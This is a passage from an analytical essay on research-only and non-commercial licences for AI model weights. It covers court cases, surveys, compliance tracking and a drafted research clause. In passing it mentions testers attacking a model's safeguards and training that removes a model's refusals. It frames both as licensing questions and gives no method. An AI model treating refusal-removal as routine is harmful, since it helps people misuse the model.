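A German judge who found NVIDIA's phrase "research or evaluation purposes only" unclear would presumably read it in the user's favour too. Mistral's long definition leaves less room for that. The photographer's success also suggests that developers may find it easier to enforce simple procedural conditions, such as Mistral's requirement that anyone who passes on its model include a copy of the terms, because a judge can check the files for the copy.

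### Photocopying maths lessons

Great Minds, an American non-profit, sells a maths course as books and also gives it away under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. School districts paid FedEx shops to copy the free version. Great Minds wanted a royalty because FedEx made a profit.

FedEx admitted that its copying was commercial and that it would have lost if it had needed the licence itself. But the Second Circuit's *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc* (2018) treats FedEx as the schools' agent, so it did not need its own licence. The judges saw no difference between a school telling its staff to make copies and paying a shop to make them. They held that if Great Minds had wanted to forbid this, it should have said so in the licence. The Ninth Circuit also ruled against Great Minds in its case against Office Depot. Authors Alliance (2020), a non-profit that advises writers,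 welcomed the two decisions as guidance for students and teachers.

AI research depends heavily on hired help of this kind. A university that rents a cloud company's computers to run a research-only model pays a business that profits from the work, but under the Second Circuit's reasoning, that doesn't break the licence unless the licence forbids it. The same reasoning should apply when a university works for a company. A university laboratory that runs an experiment for a drug company could be the company's agent, and the use would then be the company's. Google DeepMind addressed this case in AlphaFold 3's terms, which expressly exclude research on behalf of commercial organisations.

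### What people think "non-commercial" means

The Cologne judges also consulted a survey. For Creative Commons' *Defining “Noncommercial”* (2009), a market research firm asked American internet users, some who posted their own work online and some who used other people's, to rate different uses from 1 (definitely non-commercial) to 100 (definitely commercial).

Both groups generally thought a use was commercial if it earned the user money or involved online advertising, but they were less certain about specific cases. They called uses by organisations, by individuals or for charity less commercial, "but not decidedly noncommercial". According to the Cologne judgment, government bodies scored between 65 and 75, which is closer to the commercial end. If the public sees a government department that way, a university hospital that bills its patients can't count on a lower score.

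More than 70% of respondents thought Creative Commons' definition of noncommercial use matched their own or was compatible with it, but they agreed much less about which uses it covered. People who post work were usually more lenient than people who use it, except about private uses by individuals. People who earned money from their own or others' work tended to rate uses as less commercial than people who didn't. In a separate, informal poll, people familiar with Creative Commons were more tolerant of advertising and of charging to cover costs.

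The survey is old and concerns things like photographs, so it can't show how people understand an AI licence. But it weakens any argument in court that "non-commercial" has an obvious everyday meaning, especially in disputes about hospitals, charities and public bodies.

### What would the developer win?

A developer that sells commercial licences can at least calculate its loss. At Black Forest Labs' 2025 price, an engineer who kept "testing" for six months without buying a licence would have cost the developer $5,994 in fees, and a lawsuit would surely cost more.

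A developer that limits a model to research for safety reasons loses no sale when someone breaches the limit, and it would want an injunction quickly. The safety terms that judges are most likely to uphold are therefore worth the least in damages, which gives companies little reason to sue over them. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their terms against competitors first.

AI companies also have a reason not to want courts to enforce their terms. Many of them train on text from websites, sometimes against the sites' own terms, which increasingly forbid training. A ruling that online terms bind every visitor would help those websites sue the AI companies. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this explains some of the silence, though companies such as Meta have mixed interests because they also want to stop others from copying their own sites.

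### Copies that lose their terms

Before it can sue, a developer has to find out that someone has broken the licence. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, checked the licence information for 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 of them, or about 38%, had a licence. Licences were more common among popular models. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models some months later and found that 85% had one.

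These counts don't show how many of the unlicensed models started out with restrictions, since many are probably abandoned experiments. Face recognition provides better evidence that restrictions disappear. Most of the GitHub projects built on Microsoft's photographs had dropped the company's non-commercial limit. A model that has been fine-tuned, compressed and renamed a few times could lose its terms in the same way, without anybody intending to break them.

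Research-only terms still seem popular. Research-only was the most common choice among the 308 licences McDuff and colleagues analysed from their online licence generator. They call the tools for checking whether anyone obeys such licences "severely lacking". Software can scan a company's code for a licensed component, but it can't detect what the company uses the component for.

McDuff and colleagues propose public forums for reporting breaches, along with two technical methods. A fingerprint is a hidden trait that lets a developer recognise its own model, and a watermark is a similar mark in the model's output. Fingerprints would work well against the start-up, because the developer could sign up as a customer and test the tax assistant. They would be much less useful against a company that runs the model privately for its own staff. A watermark in a faked voice recording might show which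 model produced it, but not who used the model or why. McDuff and colleagues think some developers may give up on monitoring and deliberately make their models bad at the tasks they want to prevent.

### What a clause does without a lawsuit

Research-only terms still change what many people do. A large company would rather buy a licence than spend two years in court, even if it expects to win. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. They also cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, a law professor, showing that people feel they should honour contracts that the law wouldn't enforce. According to one news report, a prominent researcher left Google in 2023 because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's output. Google denied doing so, and he soon went back.

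Investors can have a similar effect on small firms. The start-up with 200 customers may go unnoticed for a year, but when it looks for funding, a careful investor's lawyers will ask which models it depends on and on what terms. If the product relied on a model with a research-only licence, the investor would at least offer a lower price, and the founders might have to switch models or pay for permission.

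Hosting sites can act faster than courts. Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan soon after the scandal over its bots, without a court ruling on whether Yannic Kilcher had broken a contract. A company that hosts its own model can close a user's account.

These informal pressures affect careful people, including some whom a research clause should help. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2 forbid users to bypass its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith researchers. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published results they disliked. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Such a penalty might stop a company from bluffing, but developers would need to know which terms are unenforceable, and the courts haven't settled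 that.

Lawmakers can also put too much trust in licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term obliging users to keep a model's ability to watermark its output. If the developer can't enforce that term, or has no reason to, compliance depends on users' goodwill. Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws against the harmful uses themselves.

That makes sense for safety, because not everyone faces the pressures that businesses do. A man who clones his former partner's voice to torment her has no investors or legal department. If a law forbids what he is doing, the police can act whether or not he ever saw the model's licence.

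## What should a research clause say?

Developers rarely sue over research-only terms, so a clause mostly affects people who read it and want to comply. They need to know before they start whether a project qualifies. If a dispute arises, the developer should be able to settle it from documents instead of arguing about what the user intended.

The clause in this section is for a developer that publishes its weights, sells licences to businesses and is worried about a few kinds of harm. It deals with licence sales and harm in separate terms, so a developer concerned about only one can leave out the other.

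### Terms for the developer's market

A research clause should let anyone use the model for free to answer a question, provided they write down the question and their method before they start. Half a page would usually be enough. The clause should apply regardless of the user's employer, because the developer loses as much money from a lost sale to a university as from a lost sale to a firm. The question can be about the model or about something else, so a biologist may use the model as a research tool. Requiring a written plan in advance stops a company from calling its work research only after the developer objects. It doesn't stop a company from writing "How do people use our assistant?" and then launching the assistant, because a question that broad doesn't limit what the company can do.

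The plan therefore needs limits too. The study may use no more people, cases or computing than its question requires, which is a small-scale version of the whaling judges' test. No single number would suit both a chatbot trial and a historian with a million pages of parish registers, although a fixed cap would be simpler. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a model puts referrals in the wrong order of urgency. If the true rate is around 5%, about 1,800 referrals are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point either way. If the hospital proposes to use 40,000, the developer doesn't have to know the smaller figure and only has to ask why the hospital chose the larger one.

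Time is easier to limit, so the clause sets an end date within a year. The user can extend the date by recording which questions remain unanswered, so a doctoral project could run for several years. An engineer whose one-week trial has lasted six months would also have to record what she still doesn't know about the model, which would be difficult if her colleagues had spent that time making adverts with it.

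The permission also has to end on an event that an outsider can date. Under this clause, it ends on the end date, when somebody pays for the model's work, or when somebody uses the model outside the plan. Stability AI's *Select a license* already has a similar rule. Research with the company's main models is free whatever the user's revenue, but anyone whose research will go into a product or service must register and may have to pay. Patent courts are more lenient and sometimes allow an inventor to charge for a test. A strict payment rule will catch a few honest trials, whose organisers will have to ask for permission, but it lets the developer settle most disputes by pointing to an invoice. Publishing a paper or a modified model doesn't end the permission, so scientists can still let others check their work.

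Outputs are harder to write terms for. If the terms cover only the model, a firm can avoid them by training a product on outputs that a university publishes. Terms that cover every output could make people seek legal advice before quoting a result. Stability AI's Community License (2024) takes a sensible middle position, under which outputs are not derivative works but a model based on them is. An earlier Llama term, reproduced in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024), barred using outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires only that a published model trained on outputs have a name starting with "Llama". That gives Meta credit but doesn't protect a market, so the clause proposed here follows Stability AI. Users may publish outputs and modified models with the terms attached, and the terms also cover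 models trained on the outputs.

Attaching the terms is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with Microsoft's face photographs, where most of the published models no longer carried the non-commercial limit. It will only partly succeed. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with no documented licence made up 31% of Hugging Face downloads in their sample for 2025. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found that more than a third of the items it examined declared no licence.

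### Terms for people's safety

The safety terms don't depend on whether the work is research, because a model that sends a patient to the back of the queue delays their care just as much when it is used in a study.

Anyone who interacts with the model has to know that they are doing so and have agreed to it. This requirement would have ruled out the Zurich team's bots on Reddit and Yannic Kilcher's on 4chan, and it puts patent law's "awareness" factor to a second use. The drawback is that some studies of deception become impossible, or need volunteers who agree in advance that some of their conversation partners will be machines.

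A research clause should say that nobody may rely on a model's output in a decision that affects a person until someone qualified has checked it independently. If a hospital is testing a model that judges how urgent referrals are, for example, a nurse must read each referral and decide its urgency before she sees the model's answer. Without the word "independently", the hospital could have one nurse approve 400 answers an hour. Independent checking means the hospital saves no staff time during the study, which is a fair sign that it is studying the model and not yet using it to run the clinic.

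*Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares licences that ban listed uses. Four of them are looser about medicine. They restrict medical advice and clinical decisions by systems without accreditation, but make an exception for "an internal research context with independent and accountable oversight". A good ethics board would probably make that exception responsible, but the Zurich experiment also had an ethics committee, and its decisions weren't binding.

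The clause gives no research exemption for making weapons that could kill large numbers of people, breaking into computers without permission, or imitating real people without their consent. Paying customers must obey this term too, because otherwise a company could buy an exemption. Developers of other models would choose other hazards, but they should keep the list about this short. Two of the licences that McDuff and colleagues compared go further and ban research on military surveillance, which would also exclude a scholar who wanted to show how well such surveillance works.

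To avoid that problem, the clause uses the biologists' distinction between measuring a danger and increasing it. Anyone may test the model for a listed hazard, but training that improves the hazardous ability needs written approval. People therefore can't justify building a dangerous model by saying they had to find out whether it was possible.

### Records

Users keep their plans and logs for two years and show them to the developer if it gives a written reason for asking. Without this duty, users who kept the worst records would be the hardest to catch. The logs need only cover dates, the model version, who had access and roughly how many times they ran it, not the content of anyone's conversations. Japan's programme suffered in court because nobody could explain the number 850, and a start-up that can't explain its 200 customers would be in a similar position.

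Many researchers already record most of what the clause would need. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how different language models represent the same text, has an appendix table listing the licence for each group of models. It also states that the team only analysed the models, for non-commercial purposes, and didn't fine-tune, alter or redistribute them. Compiling this information probably took an afternoon.

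The developer also needs a record of who accepted the terms, because it has no contract with anyone who didn't. The Swiss team behind the Apertus models puts its downloads behind a page that records each user's agreement to a use policy, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Such a page costs little, but it doesn't help against people who download a copy from somewhere else.

### The clause in full

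**Market terms**

- You may use the model free to answer a question if you first write down the question and your method.
- Set an end date within a year, extendable if you record what remains unanswered. Use no more people, cases or computing than the question needs.
- This permission ends on that date, or sooner if anyone pays for the model's work or uses it outside your plan.

**Safety terms**

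- Anyone interacting with the model must know it and have agreed.
- Nobody may rely on an output in a decision that affects a person until someone qualified has checked it independently.
- No user, paying or not, may use the model to make mass-casualty weapons, break into computers without permission or imitate real people without consent.
- You may test for these abilities, even by attacking safeguards, if you keep the results secure and report them to us. Training that improves them needs our written approval.

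**Terms for both**

- You may publish outputs and modified models with these terms attached. They also cover models trained on the outputs.
- Keep plans and logs for two years. Show them to us if we give a written reason.

### The six cases again

The table applies the clause to the six cases that existing licences handled so differently.

| Case | Market terms | Safety terms | Still uncertain? |
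|---|---|---|---|
| A. Doctoral student with a company grant | Allowed, whoever funds it | No obstacle | **Yes**, if the company is really buying the model's predictions |
| B. Engineer's trial week | Allowed with a short plan; using the pictures in adverts ends the permission | No obstacle | No |
| C. Free pilot for 200 customers | Allowed only with a real question, an end date and a reason for the number 200 | Customers must know and agree, and someone must check answers before customers act on them | **Yes**, on whether the question needs 200 people |
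| D. Hospital that sorts referrals and collects data | Not allowed, because sorting every referral goes far beyond the question | Not allowed unless staff judge each referral independently | No; running the model later on referrals that staff have already sorted is fine |
| E. Product trained on a university's published outputs | The university may publish; the firm needs a commercial licence | No obstacle, unless a listed hazard is involved | **Yes**, because the firm never accepted the terms |
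| F. Tester with no employer | Allowed | He may test, store securely and report; training needs approval | **Yes**, on whether removing the model's refusals counts as improving a dangerous ability |

Four of the six cases are still somewhat uncertain, but in most of them the uncertainty is now about something narrower than the meaning of "research". In case A, the developer would check the grant agreement to see whether the company chose the molecules and paid for each result. In case C, a start-up can quite easily justify involving 200 people if it is looking for a fault that affects one customer in 100, but not if it only wants "feedback".

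Case E is the weakest result. The clause binds only the university, and better drafting can't fix that.

Case F depends on how to classify training that stops a model refusing requests. Researchers sometimes do this briefly to find out what the model could do for someone who had trained it the same way. The training adds no knowledge of chemistry, but it makes the model more useful to a poisoner. The cautious reading is that the researcher needs approval, and a developer should include an example of this in its guidance.

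The market terms would work badly for a model whose likely buyers are researchers. A drug company could write an excellent plan for each molecule it tested with a model like AlphaFold 3 and never owe anything. The developer of such a model should also end the permission when a result goes into a product. Stability AI's registration rule shows how to word this. Under that rule, the revenue of whichever organisation makes the commercial use also counts, so a company couldn't avoid the fee by having a small laboratory do the work.

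### Licences that don't use the word "research"

A developer may not need a research clause. Some companies instead protect their market by requiring users above a certain size to pay, ask permission or meet some other condition.

| Licence | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, Community License | $1 million a year in revenue from any source | Commercial use needs a paid licence; research stays free |
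| Meta, Llama 3.2 | 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release | The company must ask Meta for a licence |
| Mistral AI, modified MIT License | $20 million a month in company revenue | No rights at all without a separate agreement |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 100 million monthly users or $20 million a month from the product | The product must display the name "Kimi K2" |

The thresholds reflect different aims. Meta's threshold, which Fortune (2023) called a "little-noticed clause", has been in its terms since Llama 2 and affects only a handful of giant companies. Meta measures it once, so a start-up that later grows to a billion users keeps its rights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, wants credit, according to the text quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Stability AI wants payment from any business of moderate size. It adopted its threshold after an earlier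 commercial licence caused "some confusion and concern", according to its *License Update*.

For a developer that mainly wants large firms to pay, a revenue threshold is surely better than any definition of research. An accountant can check revenue in a few minutes, and a company can't change it by renaming a project. If the user is below the threshold, no one has to decide whether the engineer's trial, the start-up's pilot or the company grant counts as research.

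A revenue threshold can have odd results for large organisations, though. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to anyone whose company or employer earns more than $20 million a month. VentureBeat points out that this also covers fine-tuned versions, whoever hosts them. Read literally, the licence bars a historian at a university with an income of more than $240 million a year from using the model for even an evening's work on parish registers, but lets a small advertising agency use it all day. Stability AI avoids this by keeping research free for organisations of any size, but it must then define research, and its definition ("academic or scientific advancement" not primarily intended for commercial advantage) depends on purpose. Revenue thresholds also do nothing for safety, since an individual fraudster would fall well below them.

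Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, instead let people use a model for most purposes and ban a list of harmful ones. McDuff and colleagues sorted the bans in the licences they examined into 22 types, from discrimination to malware. The listed-hazard term above is a very short version of the same idea. Some RAILs, such as one designed for people who write AI papers, also limit use to research, while "OpenRAIL" licences do not.

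Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) spread quickly at first. Among Hugging Face models that had a licence, the share with RAILs rose from 1% in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024, according to McDuff and colleagues. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* reports that the share had fallen to 12.1% by May 2025, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The number of models with RAILs still grew, from 41,700 to about 78,000, but the number of other models grew faster. Chae and colleagues found that 17.8% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had custom licences with built-in use bans.

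Some large developers have since moved away from such bans. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* tied its downloadable models to a separate policy on prohibited uses. In April, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the new version would have the Apache 2.0 licence, an ordinary open-source licence, so that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta released its Muse Glimmer model under the same licence in August, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. DeepSeek had already restricted the use of its V3 model and then released R1 without such restrictions. A list of bans has the advantage of applying whether or not a project is called research. But it brings in no money, and companies competing for developers' attention seem to have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

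Software companies also protect their markets with restrictions that expire. The Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB created, lets anyone copy, alter and test a program but requires the owner's permission to use it in production. The program becomes open source on a date the owner chooses, no later than four years after release. The Functional Source License, from the software company Sentry, bans only competing uses, and the ban expires after two years.

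This suits AI models well. They lose their commercial value quickly, so a developer could set the period at twelve months and lose little. A date is also the only boundary in this subject that nobody can relabel. The start-up and the developer can still argue about what counts as "production" during the first year, and a date is the wrong tool for safety, because a model that can clone voices can still do harm after the date passes.

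A developer can also sell a short evaluation licence. The engineer's company pays for a month, tries the model on its own systems, and then either buys it or deletes it. Courts are more willing to enforce a signed contract like this than terms on a download page. But at Black Forest Labs' 2025 price, the contract might cost more in lawyers' time than it brought in. One of PolyForm's standard licences offers a simpler option, a free trial of less than 32 days. Neither option helps students or spare-time testers, who don't intend to buy anything.

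A revenue threshold combined with an expiry date is probably the best choice for a developer with only commercial concerns. The research clause is more useful to a developer whose customers include many small businesses, since a threshold high enough to exempt universities would exempt most of those businesses too. Either approach could include the safety terms.

### Objections

Supporters of open-source software reject the whole approach because they think everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and share altered versions. The Open Source Definition, the test for whether a licence counts as open source, forbids discrimination against any field of work. The clause fails that test, as do revenue thresholds and RAILs. Stability AI described its revenue-capped licence as a recommitment to "core open source principles", and a user rightly objected in a Hugging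 Face discussion titled *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*. A developer that uses the clause should call its model something other than open source, such as "free for research", and accept that it will lose the AI Act's relief for open-source models.

The objection is weaker as an argument against offering the model on these terms. If the developer can afford an open licence, it should use one, and nobody needs a research clause. But often the realistic alternative is a model that stays on the company's servers, where outsiders can't study it nearly as well. An expiry date for the market terms would answer much of the objection, but the safety terms would remain.

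The Apertus team puts its safety terms in a separate policy next to an open-source licence. Chae and colleagues doubt that this works, because Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and doesn't allow limits on use. They would rewrite the licence itself and attach the policy to it. That is probably legally sounder, but the result would no longer be open source.

Keeping records would be a burden, mostly for small laboratories with no administrative staff. Paperwork caused long delays for the agricultural biologists surveyed after the Duke ruling. The clause avoids the worst of this by requiring no signature or approval before ordinary work starts. A laboratory that has applied for a grant or an ethics review has already written the plan. Logs are more of a nuisance for a student who runs a model on three borrowed machines, and a developer could reasonably waive them for studies with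 no outside users and no listed hazard.

Even so, careful researchers will do paperwork that careless ones skip. Keeping the clause short reduces that unfairness but doesn't remove it.

The most serious complaint is that vague safety terms let a developer refuse whomever it likes. In this clause, "qualified" and "secure" could mean almost anything, and the developer decides whether to approve training on a listed hazard. Companies tend to reserve such decisions for themselves. Meta may grant or refuse a licence above its threshold "in its sole discretion", and Stability AI's licence incorporates a use policy that the company can update. A company could use powers like these against a researcher who had embarrassed it.

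A research clause should use the list of hazards in force when the user downloaded the model, so the developer can't add a topic after seeing a paper it dislikes. The developer should decide requests for approval within 30 days and give written reasons, and an outside reviewer such as a university ethics board should be able to overrule a refusal. Worked examples would make "qualified" and "secure" clearer. Standard wording across companies would also help, since one developer interviewed by McDuff and colleagues said people found it difficult to tell custom licences apart.

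The clause requires testers to get permission before making the model more dangerous. If they are showing that it is already dangerous, the clause asks them only to report what they find, because a small developer may have nobody to run an appeal and no term can make a hostile company fair.
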